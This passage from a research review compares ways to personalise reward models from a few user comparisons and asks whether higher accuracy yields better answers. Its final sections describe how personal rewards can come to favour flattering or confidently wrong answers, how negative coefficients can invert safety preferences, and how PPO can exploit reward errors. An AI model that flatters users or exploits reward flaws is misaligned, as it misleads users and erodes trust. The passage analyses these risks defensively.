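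One possible explanation for the null result on PRISM is that its answers are too alike. Zhang and colleagues tried several standard training methods on PRISM and couldn't teach a model traditional or survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security), because so few answers expressed them. Personal coefficients would have the same difficulty. But the answers in Community Alignment were written to differ, and RBD found no personal signal there either, so similarity between answers can't explain both null results.

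RBD, LoRe and MRM all start from a reward model trained to predict a general preference, and its embedding may represent quality well but contested values poorly. Fixed directions are also poorly suited to tastes that change with the subject. VRF adjusts the whole network during training and still gains only one or two points, which suggests that better embeddings alone won't reveal large differences. A larger network trained on more people might do better.

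Some annotators in Community Alignment judged many of the same sets of answers, which makes it possible to separate taste from noise without embeddings. A researcher could check whether pairs of these annotators who agreed on one half of their shared sets also agreed more than usual on the other half. If they did, a better basis would have stable differences to learn. If not, most of the disagreement would be noise or specific to each prompt, and no fixed coefficients could predict it.

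## Comparison with fine-tuning, prompting and other ways to adapt

Fitted coefficients beat a shared model by at most two points on real annotators' choices, possibly because a weighted sum of fixed directions is too rigid. If so, a more flexible method should do better. A developer can instead retrain some or all of the network for each user, have a second network summarise the user, or put the user's comparisons in the prompt. Nearly all the direct tests use simulated users or measure word overlap, so they are better evidence of which method learns most from a few comparisons than of how much real people would gain.

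### Fine-tuning the network for each user

Fine-tuning a reward model on one person's comparisons can change any of its weights, so the result isn't limited to combinations of K directions. But it requires a private copy of the model for each person. At 16 bits per weight, a copy of a model with 2 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes, while 32 coefficients take up 64 bytes. Barreto and colleagues considered it infeasible to retrain the whole model for each of their 500 simulated new users.

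Fine-tuning also needs far more data. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each simulated user, these models needed 25 times as many comparisons as PReF to perform equally well.

Lee and colleagues compared fine-tuning with HyRe on a small artificial classification problem. Each training point had five coordinates, all positive in one class and all negative in the other. Many different boundaries therefore fitted the training data. In the target task, points could have any mix of signs, and a randomly chosen linear boundary separated the classes. HyRe was more accurate with a few labelled points from the target task, but fine-tuning became more accurate than HyRe as the number of labelled points grew.

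The crossover reflects a bias-variance tradeoff. HyRe can only average its existing heads, so if no average matches the target, some error (the bias) remains however many examples it gets. Fine-tuning can remove that error, but it has to estimate many more quantities, so with only a few examples the result depends heavily on which ones it was given (the variance).

The theory of coefficient errors gives a rough idea of where the crossover comes for a reward model. Suppose K fitted coefficients have a total squared error of 4K/n, plus a fixed amount B for the part of the user's taste that the basis can't represent. Fine-tuning has no such B, but its error is 4D/n, where D is the effective number of quantities it estimates. Fine-tuning then becomes more accurate when

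n > 4(D − K)/B.

D should be much smaller than the number of weights, because many changes to the weights hardly affect the reward. With B = 0, the two methods need data in the ratio of D to K, so if that ratio is 25 and K = 8, D is about 200. If the user has a coefficient of 1 on one missing direction, B is 1 and the crossover comes at 768 comparisons. With a coefficient of 0.5, it comes at about 3,100. A penalty or early stopping would help fine-tuning and make the crossover come earlier, but probably not as early as ten comparisons.

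With plenty of data, fine-tuning is clearly better. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on the training sets for the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of Anthropic HH, a dataset of human judgements, to get an upper bound for HyRe.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 68.0% | 52.2% |
| HyRe adapted to helpfulness | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| HyRe adapted to harmlessness | 64.2% | 57.7% |
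| Fine-tuned on helpfulness | 73.0% | 32.6% |
| Fine-tuned on harmlessness | 32.1% | 73.3% |

Fine-tuning gained 21 points on harmlessness and 5.0 on helpfulness, while HyRe gained 5.5 and 0.4. Lee and colleagues cite this table as part of their evidence that reweighting beats fine-tuning when data are scarce, but the fine-tuned models had the full training sets and did better on both targets. The evidence for HyRe's advantage with little data comes from the artificial problem.

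Each fine-tuned model scored about 32% on the other half, far below chance, so it had learned to prefer the wrong answer there. Either model would poorly serve a person who wants helpful answers to some prompts and cautious answers to others. HyRe lost much less accuracy on the other half, because averaging existing heads can't change the reward as drastically.

### Refitting only the last layer

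It takes less compute to freeze the body of an ordinary reward model and refit only its last layer for each user. Barreto and colleagues tried this with the simulated users who like or dislike 13 properties of a text. They trained a shared reward model on the raters' pooled choices, then refitted the 1,024 weights of its last layer to ten comparisons from each new user.

| Model | Numbers fitted per user | Accuracy for new users |
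|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 0 | 62.6% |
| Shared model with refitted last layer | 1,024 | 62.9% |
| Reward-feature model | 32 | 70.5% |

Refitting gained practically nothing. Barreto and colleagues suggest that features learned without rater identities can't capture how users differ. This is plausible here because 70% of raters liked each property, so the shared model only had to learn something close to the sum of the 13 properties, and its training didn't reward representing them separately.

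But ten comparisons might have been too few even if the embedding did keep them apart. The earlier formula for averaging a user's projections gives 70% accuracy after ten comparisons when the taste lies among 13 equally variable directions, and 52.5% when it lies among 1,024. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true figure should be in between.

The optimiser may also have contributed. The refit started from the shared model's last layer and used a learning rate of 0.00001, with about 384 updates per user. Those updates may have hardly moved the weights, which would explain why accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points.

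Making the refitted part more flexible didn't help. Barreto and colleagues also froze the body and trained a small non-linear network together with the new users' coefficients. With three hidden layers, the network scored 55.4% after ten comparisons per user and 57.1% after a hundred. With five, it scored 52.4% and 56.2%. All four scores are below the unadapted model's 62.6%.

DRM seems to contradict the result for the last layer. It also learns its directions without rater identities, yet five comparisons raised its accuracy on the RPR benchmark from 71% to 90%. The two tests differ in several ways:

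- **The taste.** A single quality, such as humour, separates the answers in each RPR category. The simulated user combines 13 tastes, and nobody wrote the answers to differ in those respects.
- **The embedding.** DRM's network had already learned from a broad collection of preferences, so humour was probably prominent in its embedding.
- **The rule.** DRM calculates its direction from the user's comparisons alone, instead of starting from the shared head and moving away in small steps.

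Pooled features may therefore be good enough only when the embedding already separates responses by the quality a user cares about. Running DRM's rule on Barreto and colleagues' shared embedding, first with ten comparisons and then with several hundred, would help show whether poor results come from information missing from the embedding or from too few comparisons.

### Learned user encodings and ideal points

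Variational preference learning (VPL; Poddar et al., 2024) trains an encoder to turn a user's comparisons into a vector, which the reward model takes as an extra input. "Variational" means that the encoder produces a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. Adapting to a new user takes one pass through the encoder and no optimisation, and the reward can depend non-linearly on the vector. VRF also has an encoder, but it converts the encoder's output into coefficients. Both methods rely on the encoder having been trained on similar users.

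With PAL, which prefers answers close to the user's ideal point, an answer can be too formal, whereas a linear score for formality always favours the more formal answer. The difference from a shared basis is smaller than it looks. Write f for an answer's position in the learned space and a for the user's ideal point. The reward is then

−‖f − a‖² = −‖f‖² + 2a · f − ‖a‖².

The last term is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect any comparison. If a is a weighted average of K prototypes, the middle term is a weighted sum of K scores, as in LoRe. Only −‖f‖² is new, and it is the same function for every user. This is exact if the mapping into the space is linear. Chen and colleagues also describe a version in which each prototype is a function of the prompt, so a user's taste can vary with the subject. In both versions, a new user needs only K weights.

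Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with both methods on their simulated users with two tastes each, using five random seeds and the same number of tuning experiments for each method.

| Comparisons from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

The paper labels these figures both as AUC-ROC and as win rates, so they can be compared with each other but not with accuracies from other tests. The margins of error are about two points, so PReF and VPL are tied at five comparisons and PReF is clearly ahead at 20. VPL stopped improving after ten comparisons. A regression keeps getting closer to the best coefficients with more comparisons, but an encoder may not, especially if it wasn't trained for longer histories.

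PAL did much better in its own test. Chen and colleagues used Reddit summaries with simulated choices, where a majority of users always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter one. With ten comparisons from each new user, the larger version of PAL scored 91.6%, close to its 92.8% for users in the training data. Models that didn't adapt to new users scored about 55%. However, PAL only had to learn which of two groups a user belonged to, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues had 84 kinds of user. A single comparison is enough to identify a user's group if the two summaries differ in length.

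PAL also scored close to chance, between 49% and 51%, on the benchmark in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026). VPL scored between 58% and 67%. The benchmark has only one question per user, so these scores reflect how well the trained models transfer to new text more than how well they adapt to each user.

Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model scored 61.6%, about the same as VPL's published result of 61.5%. That test used the same four simulated raters for training and evaluation, so it doesn't measure adaptation to new users either.

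### Putting the comparisons in the prompt

In-context learning changes no weights. The developer puts the user's comparisons in a language model's prompt and asks it which of two new answers the user would prefer. This requires no basis or training raters, but the model has to process the examples, or keep them in memory, whenever it scores an answer.

Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten comparisons from each of their simulated users, but both models predicted the users' other choices at about chance level. They suspected that the models had judged answers by their usual standards, which have little to do with the features these users cared about, such as vowels or adverbs. So they also tested a user who always prefers the answer that GPT-4 had rated more helpful. Gemini scored 63.4% with no examples and 62.0% with ten, and GPT-4o scored 63.9% with ten. The examples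 still made no useful difference, but there was less to learn from them because this user mostly preferred what the model would have chosen anyway.

Prompting works better when the preference is easy to put into words. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of comparisons where the right choice is to refuse, Lee and colleagues found that ten examples raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 44.4% to 64.7%. HyRe was more accurate throughout but gained less, rising from 58.6% to 71.3%. On a second set about refusals, GPT-4o-mini gained 3 points and HyRe gained 6. More examples didn't always help. The accuracy of a prompted Llama-3.1-8B on Do-Not-Answer fell from 63.4% with ten examples to 41.2% with twenty. Accuracy rose more steadily in the earlier test by Pitis and colleagues, where GPT-4 Turbo first turned a user's choices into a written profile.

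In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, to read four of a user's comparisons before scoring a new answer. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in those comparisons, keeping only cases where the swap should reverse the user's preference between the new answers. Of the predictions that were right before the swap, only 14% changed, though all of them should have.

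The models did use the examples in some way. On one dataset, including them raised training accuracy from 48% to 97%, but test accuracy was only 53%. Wang and colleagues think the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before. Telling the models to pay attention to the labels raised the share of changed predictions from 7% to 9% on one dataset and lowered it from 21% to 8% on another.

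These results may not apply to current frontier models, since Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o are now several generations old. Ma, Gao and colleagues tested newer models on 2,830 pairs of answers. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet a particular user's requirements and another to avoid them. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash chose the answer meant for the user 65% to 76% of the time without knowing anything about the user, partly because some personal requirements are also things most people want.

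Adding the user's relevant past questions to the prompt lowered the average accuracy of the reward models tested. A planner trained to turn those questions into a list of likely requirements recovered the loss and often improved on the original accuracy. This suggests that the hard part is working out what the questions imply, but past questions are less direct evidence of taste than comparisons are.

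Newer models also have trouble judging personalised answers in general. According to *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), the scores of small trained reward models had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of such answers. The stronger language-model judges, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did about as well. The human annotators agreed only moderately among themselves, which limits how high the correlation could be. These results don't show how much a current frontier model would learn from ten labelled comparisons, and the chance-level results from 2024 models are a poor guide.

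A user can also describe their tastes directly in a system prompt, which Shenfeld and colleagues compared with PReF on generated answers.

### Changing weights during a forward pass

Wang and colleagues propose Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT) as an alternative to putting comparisons in the prompt. It stores them in a few of the network's weights, called fast weights, while the network reads them:

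1. In every sixth layer, P-TTT picks one matrix W, which multiplies a vector of internal activations k.
2. For each of the user's comparisons, it records this vector at the end of the chosen answer (k⁺) and at the end of the rejected answer (k⁻).
3. It updates the matrix to W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ. The step size η is fixed, and v is a vector calculated from the weights of the reward head.
4. To score a new answer, it uses the updated matrix at the answer's last token and the original matrix everywhere else.

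The update has a direct formula, so the system doesn't need to compute gradients through the network for each user. All the slow learning happens beforehand, when the developer trains the shared network to predict well after such updates.

Wang and colleagues analyse a single layer to explain the effect. In the simplest case, where v is the reward head itself, a new answer with activations k has its reward changed by

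η‖v‖² Σ(kᵢ⁺ − kᵢ⁻) · k.

The sum is the user's average difference between chosen and rejected answers, multiplied by n, so in this case P-TTT adapts in nearly the same way as DRM. But it works on internal activations, adds the result to a shared reward and is not restricted to K directions. Training probably matters more than the formula, because it shapes the activations so that a simple sum of differences is useful.

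The formula also explains why P-TTT changed 78% of its correct predictions in the label-swapping test, compared with 14% for in-context learning. Swapping every label reverses the sign of the sum and therefore of the whole correction. Reversing all of a user's choices likewise turns PReF's fitted c into −c, but it can't reverse the sign of LoRe's coefficients, because they can't be negative.

The P-TTT paper doesn't compare the method with PReF or LoRe. The closest method it tests is MRM, which also fits a weighted sum of base functions. The table gives accuracies for a 0.5-billion-parameter network with four comparisons per user.

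| Method | Two user types | Four user types | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| In-context learning | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| MRM | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

P-TTT beat MRM by 3 to 6 points here and by 2 to 5 points with a network of 1 billion parameters. VPL did no better than the shared model on two of the three datasets with the larger network, and it only about matched the shared model on the first two datasets with the smaller network. These results are much weaker than VPL's strong result in PReF's test.

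The table provides little evidence of how well the methods adapt to new users. In the first two datasets, each user type judges answers by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and the same types appear in training and testing. PersonalLLM includes 20 new users, but Wang and colleagues report one combined accuracy for them and the 100 training users. A method that recognises familiar users well could therefore score highly on all three datasets and still adapt poorly to new ones.

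P-TTT scored a batch of answers 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as in-context learning, and 6 to 10 times as fast as a method that fine-tuned the model for three steps per user.

### Using a profile and no comparisons

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses no preference comparisons. A small ranking network, with about 3 million parameters in its standard form, chooses among answers from a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. It scores each answer using the language model's embeddings of the request, the user's profile and the answer itself. The profile is existing text, such as a few of the user's old tweets or a summary of their reviews, and the method fits no parameters to a new user.

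To train the ranker, Ma, Zhang and Zhao generated 64 answers to each prompt and scored each answer by its word overlap (ROUGE-L) with a reference text specific to the user. The ranker learned to predict these scores.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao compared it with PReF, LoRe and other methods on the task of explaining why a product or place suits a particular user. The other methods need comparisons, so they built these from up to eight of each user's earlier interactions, treating the candidate with the higher overlap as the chosen one. Each method then picked one of the same 64 answers, and the table shows the overlap of the picked answers. It includes group preference optimisation (GPO), which trains a transformer on many users to score new answers after reading one user's labelled examples.

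| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| Profile-based ranker | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |

The ranker beat PReF and LoRe on all three datasets without any comparisons from the user. (The formatting fault in LoRe's released code is unlikely to explain its low scores, because LoRe, PReF, VPL and PAL all used the ranker's embeddings.)

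Ma, Zhang and Zhao also gave each user somebody else's fitted parameters or examples, and the overlap changed by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, including their own. The ranker leads PReF by 0.004 to 0.016, so almost none of that lead can come from knowing the individual. It mostly reflects a better shared ranking, and doesn't show that a profile gives the system more information about a user's taste than eight interactions do. The ranker also had an advantage in training, because it learned from the overlap scores themselves, while PReF and LoRe learned only which of two answers had the higher score.

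Ma, Zhang and Zhao explain that the language model saw the profile when it wrote the candidates, so most of the personalisation happened before any method chose among them. Eldagla and colleagues also found no effect when they swapped directions between real annotators, although the answers in those datasets weren't written from a profile. Coefficients might add more when the candidates aren't already personalised, or when the user has tastes the profile doesn't reveal.

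The ranker also did worse than conventional fine-tuning when there was plenty of data. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, fine-tuned separately on each of nine datasets but not for each user, chose better answers on all nine. The largest version of the ranker, with 30 million parameters, achieved between 45% and 94% of that model's improvement over random choice and took about a ten-thousandth of the time to score answers.

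The last table lists the main options. Its data ranges come from tests of very different difficulty, so they show what researchers have tried but aren't a ranking of the methods.

| Method | Parameters per user | Data range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted coefficients (PReF, reward-feature models, LoRe) | K, usually between 2 and 50 | About 5 to 50 comparisons | Can't represent tastes outside the basis |
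| Reweighted heads (HyRe) | 100 weights | 1 to 40 examples per task | Limited to averages of existing heads |
| Refitted last layer | One per embedding dimension (1,024 in the test) | No gain with 10 comparisons | Too many weights for a small adaptation set |
| Separate or fine-tuned model | Up to billions | Probably hundreds or thousands of comparisons | Storage, computing cost and overfitting |
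| User encoding (VPL) | One vector | 4 to 20 comparisons; levelled off at 10 in PReF's test | Depends on similar users in training |
| Ideal points (PAL) | K weights | 5 to 20 comparisons | Results vary widely between tests |
| In-context learning | None | 1 to 80 examples | Small models often disregard which answer the user chose |
| Test-time training (P-TTT) | A simple change to one matrix in every sixth layer | 4 comparisons | No separate results for new users |
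| Profile-based ranker | None | No comparisons, but some written history | Swapping users' profiles hardly changes its choices |

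## Trials that changed the answers people receive

A reward model can predict a recorded choice just by scoring two existing answers, but improving the answers people receive also requires using the personal reward to produce new text. A few trials did this, with encouraging results. Most of them used simulated users, though, and the one with real people lacked the control needed to tell whether the coefficients had to be personal.

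### From coefficients to text

The simplest approach is best-of-N sampling, in which the model generates N answers and the system returns the one with the highest personal reward. Generating N answers takes N times as much computation as generating one, and the system can only choose among those answers. If the model almost never produces jokes, a user who loves humour gains little from a choice among 40 serious answers.

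Guided decoding changes the answer as the model writes it. A language model picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, according to each token's probability. Guided decoding multiplies the probability of each likely token by exp(βV) and rescales the results to add up to one. V is the estimated final reward if the answer continues with that token, and β sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose the model gives "Dear" a probability of 60% and "Hey" 40%, and V is 1 point higher for "Hey". With β = 1, the probability of "Hey" rises to 64%.

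The weighted sum makes this practical for many users. If V_k is the expected score on basis function k when the model finishes the answer without guidance, then

V for a user = c₁V₁ + … + c_K V_K,

so the developer can train K value estimators once and combine them for anybody. (This is an approximation, because the system will guide the later tokens too.) The cost depends on the design of the estimator. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) describes one design that needs a separate pass through the reward model for each candidate token, and another that scores all the candidates in one pass. With 20 candidates per step, a 300-token answer takes 6,000 passes with the first design and 300 with the second.

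A developer can also train one language model for each basis reward and combine the models. *Rewarded soups* (2023) does this by averaging the models' weights. Such averages tend to work well in experiments, though theory doesn't fully guarantee that they will. Averaging suits LoRe's coefficients because they are non-negative and add up to one. A negative coefficient, such as −0.5, would mean extrapolating away from a model, which is probably riskier.

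| Approach | What the developer needs | Status with fitted coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | A batch of answers and their basis scores | Tested with simulated users and, in PReF's study, with real people |
| Guided decoding | Value estimates for unfinished answers | Tested by PReF with simulated users |
| Combined models | One trained model per basis reward | Proposed for LoRe and reward-feature models |

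### PReF's study with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT with a focus on science and engineering. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts in a web app, with two answers to each, and chose the better answer or neither. PReF selected the first 15 prompts and fitted the volunteer's coefficients to those choices. The last 15 prompts were selected at random and served as the test. The volunteers didn't know that the two halves had different purposes.

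The reward directions came from the simulated users with two tastes each, so the study also tested whether directions learned from simulated users are useful for real people.

In the test half, one answer was GPT-4o's ordinary response, limited to a short paragraph. For the other, GPT-4o revised that response many times, each time guided by a random pair of qualities, and PReF picked the revision that scored highest on the volunteer's personal reward. This is best-of-N sampling with deliberately varied candidates. Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, and they used revisions so that the two answers would differ as little as possible in other ways.

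The personalised answer won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. The interval excludes 50%, so the preference for the personalised answers is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. If the interval reflects the spread between volunteers, their win rates had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, roughly twice what chance would produce with 15 judgements each. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of qualities may not have included any that mattered to the indifferent volunteers. The chart of individual results covers 25 people, although the text gives 28.

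### Would one set of coefficients have won as often?

The volunteers only compared personalised answers with the default, so the study can't show whether the personalised answers won because they suited each person. The winning answer had been through a second draft, and PReF had picked it from a large pool. Either step could have made it better for nearly everyone.

The choice of volunteers makes this more of a concern, because researchers in technical fields at two neighbouring universities may well have similar tastes. If all 28 liked concise, confident answers, PReF would learn the same coefficients for each of them and win without adapting to individual tastes. The wide spread in win rates doesn't rule this out, since volunteers could differ in how much they liked the same kind of revision.

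A better control would pick a revision from the same pool using the average coefficients of the other volunteers. The average of the simulated users would be useless, because their tastes were designed to cancel out. Eldagla and colleagues ran similar controls on recorded choices and found that real annotators' own coefficients had no advantage. If people preferred the personal pick to the average pick 55% of the time, an experiment would need about 780 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. At 15 judgements each, it would need at least 52 people.

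Shenfeld and colleagues included a single reward shared by all users in their simulations. On the PRISM profiles, PReF's win rate against unpersonalised answers was only about 10% higher than the shared reward's. PReF won 80.2% of the time with ten comparisons, so the shared reward must have won roughly 70%. Most of the improvement over unpersonalised answers therefore didn't depend on knowing the individual. For the simulated users whose tastes cancelled out, PReF's lead over the shared reward was more than 25%. With real volunteers, the lead could fall anywhere between these two figures.

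### Simulated users as judges

The 80.2% comes from the test with PRISM participants simulated by GPT-4o. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open language model, wrote the answers with guided decoding. PReF won 76.7% of the time with five comparisons. Answers that followed the system prompts (standing instructions to a language model) written by PRISM's real participants won 61.9% of the time.

The test is good evidence that PReF can learn a language model's idea of a person from a few choices and then steer text towards it. It does not show that five comparisons convey more about a person than their own description does. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons in the role of each participant, and a language model also judged the final answers, which the participants never saw. If the judge played the same role, PReF had five examples of the judge's own decisions, while the system prompt had none. The system prompt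 had an advantage too, because the profile that GPT-4o worked from included it.

Barreto and colleagues had their simulated users with 13 tastes judge new answers. Two versions of Gemma 2 each wrote 20 answers to every test prompt. A shared reward model and a personalised reward-feature model fitted to 30 comparisons then each chose the answer it rated highest among up to 40 candidates. The user's formula decided which choice was better, so the verdicts are certain. The personalised model's choice won more often, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates. The answers came from different language models than the training data did, so the features worked on unfamiliar text.

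A rough estimate of the benefit assumes that predicted and true scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ. Accuracy on pairs is then 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, and the best of 40 answers by predicted score has a true score about 2.16ρ standard deviations above average. The personalised model's accuracy of 76.6% therefore corresponds to a gain of 1.6 standard deviations, and the shared model's 62.6% to a gain of 0.8. This trial includes a shared-model control, which the human study lacks, but its users' preferences concern features such as vowels and adverbs.

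A researcher with recorded data from real people can give a language model someone's past choices and ask which new answer that person would prefer. *EXACT* does this for ten users with 15 prompts each, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The judge is given the same choices that the method learned from, so the method still wins if both infer the same wrong preference. With 150 judgements, the margin of error is also about 8 points.

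Bose and colleagues caution more generally that language-model judges tend to favour majority tastes over minority ones, because they typically learn from a single ranking meant to represent everybody. These judges also handle near-ties badly.

Judges do better when the criteria are explicit. In *Personalized RewardBench*, a judge given each user's written requirements agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. These were easy cases, because the answers in each pair were designed to differ on those requirements, and the annotators used the same requirements instead of their own tastes. The result shows that a judge can check whether an answer follows a stated preference, but it is weak evidence of how well the judge would recognise a taste that the person has never put into words.

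A system can also have a high win rate without giving different users suitably different answers. Some metrics measure this by comparing the differences between users' outputs with the differences between the texts those users should have received. In *Not All Is Lost* (2026), fixing how a headline-writing system represents its users raised three such scores by 21% to 39%, while some ordinary quality scores fell or hardly changed.

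### Does higher accuracy mean better answers?

Ma, Gao and colleagues tested this with six general reward models that had no information about the user. They measured each model's accuracy on their benchmark, then used the model to improve a very small language model in two ways: best-of-16 sampling and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. A judge scored the resulting answers against each user's requirements. Without any reward model, the average score was 0.136.

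| Reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model led to the best answers with both best-of-16 and PPO, but the least accurate came a close second. The rank correlation between accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. This is thin evidence for Ma, Gao and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a language model. Two random orderings of six models would match at least this well about a third of the time for best-of-16 and a quarter of the time for PPO. InternLM2 1.8B accounts for most of the mismatch, and without it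 the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9.

PPO training with two of the reward models made the language model worse, even though those reward models were correct roughly two-thirds of the time. Ma, Gao and colleagues had turned off the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, which probably made mistakes in the reward easier to exploit.

Other studies also find a weak link. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained language models with 13 different reward models and compared several measures of reward model accuracy with the true improvement. All the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. For guided decoding, *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) reports rank correlations (Kendall's τ) of 0.08 to 0.31 between a reward model's accuracy and how well the steered language model distinguishes preferred from rejected answers. If ties are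 ignored, the more accurate of two reward models is also the better guide 54% to 66% of the time.

Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that this measurement can be misleading if the language model's own answers are very different from those in the set.

Selecting the highest-scoring answer also magnifies rare mistakes. Suppose a reward model gives extremely high scores to a kind of bad answer that makes up 2% of what the language model writes. Only about 4% of random pairs contain exactly one such answer, so accuracy on pairs falls by at most 4 points. But a batch of 40 answers has a 55% chance of containing at least one, and best-of-40 will then return one.

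Choosing from a larger batch can make answers worse. Ma, Zhang and Zhao found that on a task based on scholarly text, the answers one general reward model picked from 64 candidates had less word overlap with the user's reference text than when there was only one candidate. The answers picked by their personal ranker improved with more candidates on all nine datasets.

None of these studies fitted coefficients to a few comparisons, so they don't directly test whether PReF's or LoRe's accuracy predicts better answers. But the studies' results make it risky to assume that users would notice a gain of one or two points in accuracy on recorded choices.

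### Rewards for harmful or flattering answers

Fitting coefficients to a user's choices produces a reward that favours whatever the user tends to choose. If someone usually picks the answer that praises their draft, their personal reward will favour praise. Held-out accuracy will also rise, because the same habit affects their other choices. Confidence was one of the qualities in PReF's simulated training data, and a system that picks the most confident of many answers may pick a wrong one. The volunteers' win rate measures which answers they liked, not whether those answers were accurate.

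A negative coefficient can undermine safety more directly if its direction scores safe answers above unsafe ones, because it makes the reward favour the unsafe ones. PReF, reward-feature models, RBD and DRM can all produce a net negative coefficient.

An unpenalised fit to a few comparisons can easily give a coefficient the wrong sign, whatever the user wants. Using more data and pulling the coefficients towards the population's values make such errors much rarer. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted RBD with a single direction to people who had mostly supplied over a hundred comparisons, 13 of 1,000 fits gave a negative coefficient, which reversed every decision the reward model made for those users.

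LoRe does not allow negative weights, which prevents this only if no basis direction favours unsafe answers. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that DRM does not control what each direction means and could learn harmful preferences from its data.

An ordinary benchmark might not reveal that a reward model has come to prefer harmful advice. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned reward models on a narrow set of harmful examples. Two of the models preferred harmful advice in 86% to 97% of test pairs from other subjects, yet their overall benchmark scores fell by less than 5.5 points. Fine-tuning can change a network far more than a few coefficients can, so this isn't evidence that personalisation would have the same effect. Still, the result suggests that developers should test safety separately for users with fitted coefficients.

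The remedies are still proposals. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made features for agreed standards such as safety, helpfulness and factuality. An extra feature offers no protection if the system fits its coefficient along with the others, so the developer would have to set it:

reward = (the user's weighted sum) + λ × (safety score), with the same λ for everyone.

Even with a fixed safety term weighted at λ = 2, an answer that scores 1 point lower on safety still wins if the user's weighted sum favours it by 3 points. If some combination of the learned directions also correlates with safety, the regression can partly cancel the fixed term for a user who ignores safety when choosing between answers. To prevent this, the developer would need to remove that combination from the basis before fitting the user's coefficients.

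Cai and colleagues propose either adding penalties during training to keep personal rewards within acceptable limits or using a shared safety model to filter the answers. A filter is stricter than a fixed term because it can discard every unsafe answer it detects before the personal reward ranks the rest, so no coefficient can restore them. A filter for factual errors or flattery would be harder to build, because these are often difficult to recognise from the text alone. A developer could test either remedy by fitting coefficients to simulated users who always choose unsafe or flattering answers, then counting how many such answers those users still receive.
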